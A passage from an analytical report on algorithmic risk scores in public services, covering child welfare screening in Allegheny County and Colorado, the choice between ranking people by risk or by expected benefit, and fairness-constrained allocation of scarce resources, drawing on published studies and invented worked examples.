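The gap in investigations also fell unevenly. Among reports with scores of 18 to 20, it shrank by 6 points, from about 9, and the reduction lasted. Across all scores, the gap dropped sharply in the year of the launch and then partly widened again. Rittenhouse and colleagues conclude that the default rule for high scores caused much of the reduction, so a tool without a default might not have the same effect.

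### Closing a gap by adding investigations

The county had commissioned an outside evaluation of the tool's first version. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) covered the first 17 months and found signs that staff made more accurate choices, particularly for white children. Racial disparities in investigations also fell. NCCPR (2019), a US group that campaigns to keep families together, accepted that the disparities had fallen but said this had happened "in the worst possible way".

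An agency can narrow a gap between groups by investigating more families, and a study that publishes only the gap does not show whether this happened. Suppose an agency investigates 50% of reports about Black children and 40% of those about white children. It can halve the gap by lowering the first rate to 45% or by raising the second to 45%. Lowering the first means five fewer investigations per 100 reports about Black children. Raising the second means five more per 100 reports about white children, and nothing changes for Black families.

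In the raw figures that Rittenhouse and colleagues give for Allegheny, the share of reports on white families that staff investigated fell by 0.7 percentage points after the launch, and the share for Black families fell by 4.0 points. Over the whole period, then, the gap narrowed because staff investigated fewer Black families, and the objection that it narrowed because they investigated more white families does not hold. The objection has more force at the top of the scale, where staff investigated more white families than before and the gap shrank most.

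Whether those extra investigations are a burden depends on whether the children needed them. Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2024), in *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems*, found that the unwarranted racial disparity in foster care was concentrated in cases with potential for future maltreatment. This suggests that agencies may leave some white children in dangerous homes. If so, investigating more high-risk white families would help protect children the agencies had overlooked, as well as narrow the gap.

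Rittenhouse and colleagues tested this by counting two kinds of mistake. A case was missed if staff did not investigate the report and the child was removed within six months. An investigation was needless if no removal followed or, under a second definition, if it confirmed no allegation. The table gives each as a share of all neglect reports.

| | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
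|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed case | 1.50% | 1.17% | 3.02% | 2.70% |
| Needless investigation (no removal) | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| Needless investigation (no allegation confirmed) | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

Every rate fell for both groups, which is evidence that the tool did more than spread the burden. Missed cases fell by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children, which Rittenhouse and colleagues interpret as a sign that the tool mainly added high-risk white families to the investigations. In percentage points, the falls were almost identical (0.33 and 0.32). Black children were twice as likely as white children to be missed before the launch and 2.3 times as likely afterwards.

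At the highest scores, needless investigations rose for both groups under the first definition and fell for both under the second. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that the benefit of finding more children in danger probably outweighs the drawbacks, partly because an investigation can lead to useful services even if the child is not removed from home. They had no data on how families experienced the investigations.

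A narrower racial gap can also come with more intervention in poor families. In *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, Eiermann (2024) studied more than a million investigations in 121 counties where investigators used scores after the screening decision. The most widely used tool flags children whose predicted chance of another confirmed case within a year is above 50%. A flag usually triggers an extra review by caseworkers and a supervisor.

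After counties adopted such tools, investigators confirmed maltreatment less often for Black and Hispanic children and about as often for white children. They confirmed it more often for high-risk children, who were especially likely to come from families on public assistance. An agency that tracked results only by race would have missed this shift towards poor families. Later confirmations did not fall, so Eiermann found no sign that the extra intervention prevented further maltreatment. Effects varied from county to county.

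### A model that predicts removal

Critics also object that the models predict removals, which are decisions by the agency and the courts and may reflect past bias as well as danger to the child. Suppose 100 Black children and 100 white children face the same danger, and the agency has removed 20 of the Black children and 12 of the white ones. A model that predicts removals accurately will tend to give the Black children higher scores, even without using race, if other records differ between the groups.

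The first version of Allegheny's tool also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The county's human services department explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that it dropped this prediction because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. The same doubt applies to removals, though they are rarer than repeat reports and follow a much more thorough inquiry than a phone call.

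Grimon and Mills compared the Colorado scores with hospital records that the model's developers did not have. Children with higher scores later suffered more harm, and the pattern was similar across race, ethnicity, sex and income. That similarity does not prove that a score of 15, for example, means the same level of harm for Black and white children.

In Allegheny, the label also affects the evaluation, because Rittenhouse and colleagues use removals to decide which choices were mistakes. They accept that removal decisions can be wrong or biased, but argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed this, since investigators never see the score. That makes it reasonable to compare outcomes over time within each group, but not necessarily to compare groups with each other. If investigators remove Black children too readily, the count of missed Black children is too high both before and after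 the launch.

### When staff overrule the score

The Allegheny tool flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for a "mandatory" investigation in its first years, according to Carnegie Mellon University research reported by AP. Staff disagreed with the scores about a third of the time. County officials replied that staff can always overrule the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues add that calculating what the tool would do without staff decisions is a theoretical exercise, because the county never meant it to run without them.

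Staff who overrule the score could correct its mistakes or bring back their own biases. Two studies used a technical fault that made the Allegheny tool show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff moved their decisions closer to the scores after the tool's launch but were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found no evidence that more experienced staff were better at compensating for the errors. It also found that staff investigated Black and white children at different rates for most score levels, but attributed the gap to the fault and other circumstances of the cases.

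Rittenhouse and colleagues found that, among the 29 staff they could follow, racial gaps in decisions varied much less from person to person after the launch. Before it, several of these staff had large gaps.

In other places, staff made little use of the score. Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman ran the third trial, in Douglas County, Colorado, and found modest effects. The county randomised each team's meeting instead of each household, so repeat reports blurred the comparison. Grimon and Mills say that this and pandemic disruption left the trial too small to detect effects on children.

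Recordings from the same trial help explain the modest effects. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, read transcripts of discussions about 207 reports, some with a score and some without. Staff paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly ignored those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the model put too much weight on a family's history and lacked information about the present situation. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision. The recordings began soon after the tool was introduced, so staff may have changed how they used the scores later.

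Haim and Vaithianathan studied a large county in the western United States where, for technical reasons, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. They used about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023. Access to the score slightly reduced investigations of low-risk children and sent more of the remaining low-risk cases to a less intrusive form of inquiry. It had no effect on higher-risk cases, and the effects on low-risk cases faded over time. The comparison is rough because morning and afternoon teams handled somewhat different cases and the records did not show exactly which meetings before the launch were in the morning.

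A rule that makes staff investigate high-scoring children would prevent this fading, and Allegheny's default may be one reason why its effects at high scores lasted. But such a rule might have added little in Colorado, because staff who could use the score as they chose had already found most of the children it would catch. Among children with the top score of 20 whom staff did not investigate, harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when staff lacked the score and only 0.1 above when they had it.

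### Who carried out the studies

Several of these researchers built the tools or have links to the people who did. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, two of the three researchers on the 2026 Allegheny study, built the Allegheny tool under contract, still work with the county and have interests in a data analytics company. Vaithianathan also led the team that built the Colorado tool. Grimon and Mills did not build that tool, but Vaithianathan's centre supplied the scores and random assignment for their trial, which belongs to a research programme she leads with Putnam-Hornstein. The team that studied the Douglas County transcripts had no part in developing that county's tool.

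The developers' involvement in a study does not always go with favourable results. Vaithianathan also co-wrote the morning-and-afternoon study, which found small effects that faded. It is more useful to compare how much each design leaves to the researchers' judgement. In Colorado, a lottery decided who got the score and hospitals recorded the main outcomes, so the developers could do little to influence the average effect on harm. The Allegheny results depend more on choices about the comparison period, the control group and what counts as a mistake, so an independent team has more reason to repeat that study first.

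## Choosing between people at highest risk and people who benefit most

The child protection scores estimate how likely the agency is to remove a child from home, but not how much an investigation would help that child. Most scores agencies use have the same limit, because they predict what happens to people without the service.

Risk is much easier to estimate than benefit, because an agency can train a risk model on records from before the service existed. Reliable estimates of benefit require trial data, which few agencies have.

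### Two rankings of the same six people

Suppose the invented employment office has six jobseekers and three places on its course, and knows exactly how each person would fare with and without the course.

| Jobseeker | Group | Chance of being out of work without the course | Chance with the course | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | A | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| Malik | A | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
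| Ana | A | 62% | 32% | 30 points |
| Tom | B | 55% | 30% | 25 points |
| Priya | B | 45% | 25% | 20 points |
| Jonas | B | 30% | 25% | 5 points |

Ranking by risk gives the places to Rosa, Malik and Ana, who are all in group A. Ranking by benefit gives them to Ana, Tom and Priya, so two of the three places go to group B. If the office ran the course for 100 sets of people like these, ranking by risk would lead to 45 more people in work, and ranking by benefit would lead to 75 more.

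The outcome gap moves in the opposite direction. Without the course, the average chance of being out of work is 34 percentage points higher in group A than in group B. Ranking people by risk narrows the gap to 19 points, and ranking them by benefit widens it to 39.

The office could still defend the risk ranking by placing more value on a job for someone with worse prospects. But to prefer Rosa to Tom, it would have to value a job for her more than five times as highly as a job for him, because the course is five times as likely to get him into work.

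### How far the rankings differ in real programmes

In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) compared the two rankings in a programme that gave cash to poor households in rural Kenya. The programme randomised when households got the money. Using data on 4,749 eligible households, the researchers predicted how much each would consume without the cash and how much the cash would add.

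They then compared the most deprived half of the households with the half that gained most. The most deprived half consumed 45% less per person, but the effect on consumption was 64% larger in the half that gained most. Only about a quarter of the most deprived households were in the half that gained most, since large households tended to gain more and small ones to be poorer. Women headed 43% of the households in the most deprived half and 20% of those in the half that gained most, so the choice of ranking also changed how many households headed by women the programme would reach.

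Haushofer and colleagues conclude that choosing households by deprivation alone is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive". They express these preferences as the sum a planner would accept instead of a 50% chance of $100. If half of the households can be served, a planner who would accept $49 would serve 68% of those that gain most and 54% of the most deprived. A planner who would accept $33 would serve 29% of those that gain most and 96% of the most deprived. The second planner is much more averse to inequality, though not everyone would call those preferences extreme. An earlier version of the paper (2022) made the stronger claim that targeting by deprivation alone was generally unattractive even for a highly redistributive planner.

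The Kenyan trial was large enough to support detailed predictions, but the choice of prediction method still mattered. Ordinary regression chose households that gained substantially less, because it greatly overestimated their gains.

Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, used data from five randomised trials to compare selecting the people at highest risk with selecting those expected to benefit most. They ranked people by predicted outcome without the treatment and by estimated treatment effect, then compared the average benefit among the people each ranking selected.

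| Trial | People in the data | Ranking by estimated effect compared with ranking by risk |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller classes in Tennessee | 3,712 | Clearly better |
| Grants to very poor households in India | 796 | No clear difference |
| Job training in the United States | 722 | Somewhat better, within the margin of error |
| Acupuncture for chronic headaches | 401 | No clear difference |
| Liquorice gargle against sore throats after surgery | 236 | No clear difference |

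Only the largest trial had a clear result. In most of the others, people at higher risk seemed to benefit more on average, but the estimates were very uncertain, and benefits varied greatly among people with the same risk. Ranking by risk tended to do better than choosing at random, but never by more than the margin of error.

Sharma and Wilder then simulated a model that could predict effects accurately, and ranking by effect did better than ranking by risk in every trial. It usually still did better when they selectively deleted records to imitate the bias in ordinary administrative data. For ranking by risk to be better, a policymaker usually had to give someone at the 75th percentile of risk at least 4.5 times the weight of someone at the 25th.

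This simulation probably overstates how well ranking by benefit works. The simulated model ranks people using their actual outcomes, and the researchers measure the gain with the same outcomes, so a person who did well for unrelated reasons counts as someone the treatment helped. The comparison using real predictions is a better guide to what an agency could achieve today. In two of the five trials, the grants and the gargle, ranking by risk did at least as well even with no extra weight on people at high risk.

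Agencies can also ask for referrals from people who know the candidates. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2024) studies READI Chicago, which offered men at high risk of gun violence an 18-month job with cognitive behavioural therapy and other support. An algorithm referred some of the men and outreach workers referred others, and a lottery among 2,456 of them decided who got an offer. Both methods found men in great danger. There were 11 shooting and homicide victimisations for every 100 men without an offer.

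The trial produced no significant change in its main measure, an index of serious violence. But among the men referred by outreach workers, arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79% and victimisations by 43%. Bhatt and colleagues had named this subgroup in advance, and both results remained significant after they adjusted for testing several outcomes. The reductions were concentrated among the referred men with higher predicted risk, which suggests that the algorithm and the outreach workers would do better together than either alone.

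Outreach workers may have known which men were ready to take a job, information that police records do not show. The trial did not test this explanation. A large effect in one subgroup also does not prove that the effect was smaller in the others, so the result is a reason to try the combined method and test it again.

### An accurate score with no measurable benefit

Wisconsin's dropout early warning system ranked pupils well by risk, but there was little evidence that it helped them. Perdomo and colleagues followed about 215,000 pupils who got a score in eighth grade. Of the pupils labelled low risk, 97% graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate risk and under 70% of those labelled high risk.

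The state recommended that schools attend first to pupils with a high-risk label, about 11% of the total. To measure the label's effect, the researchers compared pupils just above and just below the cut-offs.

| Change in label | Pupils near the cut-off | Effect on graduating on time (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| From low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1) |
| From moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points (−2.0 to 11.6) |

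Both intervals include zero, so the study detected no effect of the label, but it cannot rule out a large one. An extra 4.8 points would be about the gap between schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles of graduation rates. Around two thirds of school districts logged on to see the scores each year. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that the state never prescribed how schools should use the scores.

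The scores also understated every group's chance of graduating, but more so for White pupils. Among pupils whose real chance of graduating was 80%, White pupils had a score of around 0.35 and non-White pupils a score closer to 0.6. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would have reached the White pupils before the non-White pupils, although both groups faced the same risk. Perdomo and colleagues found the same pattern for pupils with disabilities and pupils from low-income families, who would also have been reached later than their risk warranted.

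The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) reported that the system wrongly flagged Black and Hispanic pupils more often than White ones, and that former pupils felt stigmatised by the labels. A group that drops out more often tends to get more wrong flags, as in the COMPAS dispute, even if the system ranks its members too low compared with White pupils at the same risk.

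An agency might respond by correcting the scores so that pupils at equal risk have an equal chance of a high-risk label. In 2019–20, over 94% of White pupils and 75% of Black pupils graduated on time. If the label has no effect on graduation, correcting the scores leaves this gap of about 19 points unchanged, and labelled pupils still face stigma. If the label adds 4.8 points to a pupil's chance of graduating, and schools label 30% of Black pupils and 8% of White pupils (invented shares), the gap narrows by about one point.

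Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether the state needed individual scores. They trained one model on everything known about each pupil and another only on facts about the school and district, such as spending and average test scores. They tested both on about 40,000 other pupils and looked at the 11% with the highest predicted risk.

| | Individual and school data | School data only |
|---|---|---|
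| Graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
| Boys | 63% | 52.5% |
| Attendance rate | 88% | 91% |

The first model is better at finding pupils at risk. But if help adds five percentage points to the graduation rate of anyone who is not already almost certain to graduate, about 220 extra pupils would graduate with either list. Choosing by school would also let the state fund smaller classes or better buildings, which it could not do by choosing individual pupils. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts, and over two thirds of the pupils at those schools were Black or Hispanic.

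The drawback is that struggling pupils in successful schools miss out. The argument also depends on how segregated Wisconsin is, and Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying it to places such as New York City. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of eviction prevention in which choosing individuals did substantially better than choosing neighbourhoods.

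### The case for each rule

Ranking people by how much they would benefit achieves more with the same number of places. An agency that repeatedly chooses people like Rosa over people like Tom leaves many more people out of work, including some who were badly off themselves.

The weakness of choosing the people who benefit most is that the agency can only estimate each person's benefit. The largest estimates tend to be too high, which is one reason to doubt the gains in the Swiss simulation. The problem is worst for small groups because the agency has the least data on them.

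However, an agency may not need a precise estimate for each person, because it only has to know who belongs above the cut-off. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues cite work by Casacuberta and Hardt showing that learning a good allocation can take less data than estimating how effects vary from person to person.

A second problem, which better data would not remove, is that estimated benefits reflect the service as it was. Suppose the course did little for many parents in group A because it ran in the evenings, when they could not attend. A benefit ranking would then give the places to group B, excluding people in group A because of a fault in the course. Fewer people from group A would take the course the next year, so the office would have little chance of finding out whether a daytime course worked for them.

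Ranking by risk avoids this, and staff can explain it to the people who miss out. A person's risk also limits how much they can gain. If a jobseeker has a 5% chance of staying unemployed, no course can reduce that chance by more than five percentage points. Where most people face little risk, ranking by risk therefore at least finds those with something to gain. Some people think that helping those in the greatest need is worthwhile in itself, even if others would gain more. Sharma and Wilder acknowledge that their comparison does not address this view, because it counts only outcomes.

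But a place is worth little to Rosa if the course barely helps her. A programme that ranks people by risk can look generous to the worst-off group while spending most of its budget on a service that does not improve their situation. If the agency has good evidence that the course would barely help Rosa, it should look for something that would help her before giving her place to someone else. Haushofer and colleagues suggest a similar approach for anti-poverty programmes, giving cash to the households that gain most from it and using other programmes to remove whatever prevents the most deprived from benefiting.

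An agency without such evidence has a reasonable case for ranking by risk, provided the service works on average. However, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues argue that when a programme serves too few people, adding places under the existing rule may do far more good than perfecting the rule. In the simplified models they build on, this advantage is greatest when capacity is very small.

### Learning what works while serving those in need

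A strict risk ranking also leaves the agency without a comparison group for the people at the top of the list. Wilder and Welle (2024), in *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need*, propose a compromise in which everyone has some chance of a place and people at higher risk have a better chance.

Let p be a person's chance of a place. The number of people a study needs to estimate the average effect is roughly proportional to the average of

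1/p + 1/(1 − p)

This is 4 when everyone has a 50% chance, and it grows quickly as p approaches 0 or 1, because the study then has few similar people to compare. The method finds the chances that make this average as small as possible, given the number of places and the minimum level of need the programme must serve.

Suppose the employment office has 100 jobseekers and 50 places. Half of the jobseekers have a 60% chance of staying out of work and the other half have a 20% chance, so about 40 of the 100 would stay out of work.

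| Chance of a place, higher-risk half | Chance of a place, lower-risk half | People in need who get a place | Study size compared with an even lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 20 | 1 |
| 80% | 20% | 26 | 1.6 times |
| 90% | 10% | 28 | 2.8 times |
| 100% | 0% | 30 | No comparison possible |

The option in the second row reaches 87% as many people in need as the strict ranking does, and it needs a study about 1.6 times as large as an even lottery would. Reaching the next two people in need would reduce what the office can learn much more sharply.

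Wilder and Welle tested the method on two sets of records from Allegheny County, where Welle works for the human services department. One covered 9,213 people who had been eligible for housing assistance, with need defined as a high risk of four or more emergency department visits in a year. The other covered 76,052 people released from jail, with need defined as the risk of returning within a year. In both, the method could achieve 90% of the best possible targeting with about 1.5 to 3 times the sample of an ordinary trial, while comparing people on either side of a strict cut-off would take 4 to 10 times the sample.

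The method can also include a fairness constraint. Without one, the programme would have reached a slightly larger share of the Black people in need than of the White people in need. Requiring similar shares narrowed the difference and barely increased the sample needed. Wilder and Welle attribute the small increase to the similar spread of risk in the two groups, and expect a larger one where predicted need is systematically higher in one group.

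They simulated the effects of the services, assuming in the main analysis that each service cut the risk of the bad outcome by a tenth. The records and risk scores were real, but no agency had yet run the lottery. The method is designed to estimate the average effect across everyone, and learning about people with the very highest or lowest scores is up to 1.5 times slower. An agency that cares most about the people at the top of the list can set the method to count only them, which lets it serve more people in need for the same precision. To compare the effects on two protected groups, the agency would still need a study several times larger.

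## Changing the programme after the results are in

After several years of lotteries, the invented employment office can trust the figures in the two-group example. Each year, eight people in group A and 12 in group B find work because of the course, which leaves the outcome gap at 20.4 percentage points instead of 20. The office could now change the service, the outreach, the number of places, the selection rule or the score. To choose, it first has to find the step where the two groups start to differ.

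### Finding the failing step

The office can compare the groups one term of the formula at a time. Recall is 20% in both groups, so the score does not explain the difference between them. Take-up is 50% in group A and 75% in group B. Among participants in need, the course prevents unemployment for 20% in group A and 40% in group B. An offer to someone in need is therefore three times as likely to lead to a job in group B as in group A.

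Of the two weak steps, the office can measure take-up sooner. It can count take-up directly, and with 120 offers to group A and 60 to group B, a 25-point difference has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the office can detect it within a year. Detecting the difference in what an offer achieves takes about five years of lotteries. The office can therefore start working on take-up long before it knows how well the course suits each group.

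| Where the groups differ | What the office could try first |
|---|---|
| Recall of the score | Check the label, then give each group its own cut-off |
| Staff decisions | Record why staff pass over people on the list |
| Take-up | Ask people why they refused, then change the hours, the deadline or the help with travel |
| Share prevented | Ask participants who are still out of work what went wrong, then test another version of the course |
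| Jobs taken from other jobseekers | Train people for occupations with unfilled vacancies |

Outreach is wasted on people who refused a place because they had found work, but people who refused because they could not attend in the evenings might accept a daytime place.

### Moving places or repairing the service

The table shows what different changes would achieve in a year. Every row except the one with a perfect score assumes that two thirds of offers go to people in need.

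| Change | Offers (A, B) | Jobs gained (A, B) | Total jobs | Outcome gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120, 60 | 8, 12 | 20 | 20.4 points |
| Move 30 places from B to A | 150, 30 | 10, 6 | 16 | 19.6 points |
| Give A all the places | 180, 0 | 12, 0 | 12 | 18.8 points |
| Double the number of places | 240, 120 | 16, 24 | 40 | 20.8 points |
| Use a perfect score | 120, 60 | 12, 18 | 30 | 20.6 points |
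| Raise A's take-up to 75% | 120, 60 | 12, 12 | 24 | 20.0 points |
| Raise A's take-up to 75% and its share prevented to 40% | 120, 60 | 24, 12 | 36 | 18.8 points |

Giving every place to group A leaves the same gap as fully repairing the course, but three times as many people find work if the course is repaired. When group A gets every place, the gap narrows partly because 12 more people in group B are out of work.

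Moving places between the groups is still the easiest change to make, since it needs no extra money and the office can do it immediately. But each extra job in group A means three fewer in group B, so the move is worthwhile only if the office values a job in group A more than three times as highly as one in group B. The real loss is probably larger, because precision usually falls as an office works further down a group's list.

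Repairs cost money and may fail. Suppose the office has to make fewer offers to pay for the full repair. If the repair works, 100 offers, split between the groups as before, would lead to as many jobs as 180 offers do now, and the gap would be 19.3 points. If it fails, the 100 offers would lead to only 11 jobs. Before committing to the repair, the office could give the new version of the course to half of group A's participants, chosen by lottery, and compare the results.

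The repair in the last row may also be impossible, because it may be that nobody knows why the course suits group A badly, just as nobody could explain why the French counselling worked better for men. Better take-up also fills 135 seats on the course instead of 105. The extra seats cost little if they would otherwise stay empty, but a lot if the office has to hire another teacher.

### Writing the goal into the allocation rule

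An agency that decides to move places must also choose how many. It can state in advance how much total benefit it would give up for a more equal result, then use a computer to find the best allocation on those terms.

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Be Fair*, did this for rides to court. They used records of 65,193 court dates from the public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, and assumed that everyone who got a ride would appear. If rides go to the clients with the largest gain per dollar, a $50,000 annual budget provides $6.86 per white client and $4.54 per Vietnamese client. Vietnamese clients tend to live farther from the courthouse, so their rides cost more.

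Their alternative gives each possible allocation a value:

value = extra appearances per client − λ × (sum of the groups' differences from average spending per client)

The agency chooses λ, which sets how many appearances it would give up to make spending more equal. Suppose there are two groups of the same size. One allocation gets 80 more people in every 1,000 to court, but spends $6 per client on one group and $4 on the other. A second gets 78 more in every 1,000 to court and spends $5 per client on both groups. The differences from average spending add up to $2 in the first allocation and nothing in the second. If λ is 0.0005, the first is worth 0.079 and the second 0.078, so the agency chooses the first. If λ is 0.002, the first is worth 0.076 and the second is still worth 0.078, so the agency chooses the second.

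An agency can set λ by asking people to choose between options like these. It can also put outcomes in the formula instead of spending, which would be closer to programme fairness.

The researchers tested the rule in simulations with 1,000 clients, a budget of $5,000 and a choice of a ride, a transit voucher or nothing. The computer had to estimate how well each option worked from the results as they came in. When it ignored group differences, the best-performing version spent $3.36 less per Vietnamese client than the $5 average. With a mild penalty for those differences, it spent $2.21 less. A heavier penalty (a larger λ) would have closed more of the gap but also led to more missed hearings.

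A rule can also favour people with poor prospects without looking at their group. Körtner and Bach (2026), in *Inequality-Averse Outcome-Based Matching*, used the Swiss records from 2003 to predict how many months each of 62,475 jobseekers would work under four programmes and under none. They then chose the assignment with the highest total of

y^(1−ε) ÷ (1−ε)

where y is the person's predicted months in work and ε is the agency's aversion to inequality. (When ε is 1, the logarithm of y takes the place of this expression.) If ε is 0, every month counts equally. As ε rises, an extra month counts for more if it goes to someone who would otherwise work little. With ε at 0.5, a month is worth twice as much to someone expected to work four months as to someone expected to work 16. With ε at 1, it is worth four times as much.

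The table gives the average gain in months of work compared with no programme. "Foreign citizens" here means people without Swiss citizenship whose native language is not German, French or Italian.

| ε | Everyone | Quarter with the worst prospects | Quarter with the best prospects | Foreign citizens | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.91 | 0.17 | 1.09 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 2.27 | 0.06 | 1.32 | 0.74 |
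| 1 | 0.85 | 2.48 | 0.03 | 1.47 | 0.64 |

Going from 0 to 1 changed the assignment of only 6% of jobseekers and worsened the average outcome by 0.05 months. The rule did not use citizenship directly, although the predictions did. Foreign citizens gained more because they had worse prospects.

The loss was small because the best programmes helped those jobseekers most. Vocational training added an estimated 6.4 months for the quarter with the worst prospects and nothing for the quarter with the best. Körtner and Bach also simulated a single programme whose gains followed other patterns. Setting ε to 1 instead of 0 reduced the average gain by 2% when the programme tended to help the worst off most, by 11% when gains were unrelated to prospects, and by 23% when it tended to help the best off most. The invented office resembles the last case, so such a rule would greatly reduce the average gain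 there. Körtner and Bach conclude that better algorithms cannot replace better programmes.

Their figures probably overstate the gains for the same reason as the earlier Swiss simulation. Their margins of error also leave out most of the uncertainty in the predictions.

Housing agencies also cannot compare everyone before allocating homes, because homes become available one at a time and cannot stand empty. In *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues (2023) designed a rule for Los Angeles. When a person registers, a model estimates her chance of staying out of homelessness with each type of housing and without any. The rule then subtracts from the estimate for each type of housing an amount for the good that the home could do for someone else, which tends to be larger for scarcer housing. She joins the queue for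 the option with the highest result, and each queue is first come, first served.

Suppose a woman has a 50% chance of staying out of homelessness without housing, 62% with a short-term rent subsidy and 75% with permanent supportive housing. If the subsidy has a price of 6 points and supportive housing a price of 20, subtracting the prices leaves 50, 56 and 55, so she joins the queue for the subsidy. To give a group more housing, an agency lowers the prices for that group and raises them for others. To equalise outcomes, it gives more weight to the estimated outcomes of the group that is behind.

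Tang and colleagues had records on 63,764 people. They fitted the rule to those assessed from 2015 to 2017 and tested it on those assessed in 2018 and 2019.

| Rule | Share staying out of homelessness for two years |
|---|---|
| No housing for anyone | 54.25% |
| Actual assignments | 59.46% |
| New rule | 62.53% |
| New rule, with housing rates for minority groups at least as high as for white people | 62.51% |
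| New rule, with outcomes for minority groups at least as good as for white people | 62.53% |

The improvement amounts to about 500 more people leaving homelessness each year, and neither fairness condition reduced it much. The condition on outcomes did not reduce the improvement at all, at least partly because the new rule already met that condition. The most vulnerable people also tended to benefit most, so serving them did not conflict with raising the total.

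These percentages are model estimates, since nobody knows how people would have fared in housing they did not get. People count as staying out of homelessness if the records show no further contact with shelters or street outreach, so someone who moves away can be counted as a success. Both problems could distort the comparison between groups.

### When better prediction is worth less than more places

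The invented office would find work for 30 people instead of 20 if its score were perfect, or for 40 if it kept its current score and doubled its places. No agency can build a perfect score, so agencies have to compare a slightly better score with a few more places. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2023) defines the prediction-access ratio as the gain from slightly more places divided by the gain from slightly better prediction.

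In his simplest model, the benefit of the service varies between people along a bell curve. If the predictions have a correlation of r with the true benefits and the programme can serve a share α of the population, the ratio is roughly

r ÷ α

Suppose the predictions explain 4% of the variation in benefits, so r is 0.2, and the programme serves 5% of people. Serving one more percentage point of the population then does about four times as much good as raising r by 0.01. The agency should add places unless they cost more than four times as much as the better predictions. The ratio of benefits is almost always higher when the outcome is a yes or no, such as finding a job.

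By this test, a score is good enough once the agency can do more with its next dollar elsewhere. But the result assumes that the service helps a large share of people and that the agency knows its costs. The result would be wrong for the Swiss job search programmes, where extra places would probably have done harm.

*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* examines the same question for a programme meant to find as many of the people in greatest need as it can. When a model explains between 15% and 85% of the variation in outcomes and there are no more places than people in need, adding one percentage point of capacity finds at least as many of them as explaining one more percentage point of the variation. Better prediction helps most when the model explains almost none of the variation, or when it explains nearly all of it and there are as many places as people in need.

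An agency can also calculate the trade-off from its own records, and the result depends on its goal. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues simulated a cash programme with survey data on 4,694 Ethiopian households. Surveying a household costs about $13, and each transfer is $100. They started from a programme that has data on 20% of households and pays 5% of them. If the goal is to reach as many households below the poverty line as possible, this programme already divides its money well between surveys and transfers. If a dollar counts for more the poorer the household is, the programme should spend more on surveys and less on transfers.

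The second case, on German jobseekers, suggests that an agency may need only a little data. Most of the improvement in finding people at risk of long-term unemployment came from records of their past dealings with the employment agency. Four other kinds of information added comparatively little.

An agency can sometimes do without individual scores. *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2024) compares selecting individuals by predicted welfare with selecting the schools, neighbourhoods or other whole units that are worst off on average. Selecting units wastes some programme places on people who are doing well, while predicting each individual's welfare uses part of the budget.

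In one version of their model, units differ evenly around an average. Let w be the average share of people who are too well off to get the full benefit, and let g be the spread between units, from 0 (all alike) to 1. Selecting units does at least as well as selecting individuals if the share of the budget spent on prediction is at least

w × (1 − g × (1 − b))

where b is the budget as a share of the cost of serving everyone. Suppose w is 30% and b is 10%. If the units are very unequal, with g at 0.8, selecting units is at least as good once prediction takes 8% of the budget. If they are nearly alike, with g at 0.2, prediction would have to take 25%. These figures hold even if the individual predictions are perfect.

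The model assumes that the agency already knows which units are worst off. Shirali and colleagues also warn that low inequality between units does not by itself make individual scores appropriate, because the scores may predict the wrong thing.

These comparisons measure total benefit or the number of people in need that a programme finds, and give little information about gaps between protected groups. Doubling the places in the invented office doubles the jobs but widens the gap to 20.8 points, because the course still works better for group B. An agency that also wants a narrower gap would have to spend some of the new money on the repair.

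### Correcting a score that has already done harm

When the score itself is at fault, replacing it helps only the people who are scored later. The US transplant system replaced its formula and also tried to compensate people whom the old one had held back.

Doctors estimate kidney function from a blood test, and a higher estimate indicates healthier kidneys. The formulas that US laboratories commonly used gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients of the same age and sex with the same test result. One widely used formula, from 2009, multiplied Black patients' estimates by 1.159. Patients who are not on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls to 20. A Black patient whose estimate would have been 18 without the multiplier got 20.9, so her waiting time did not start.

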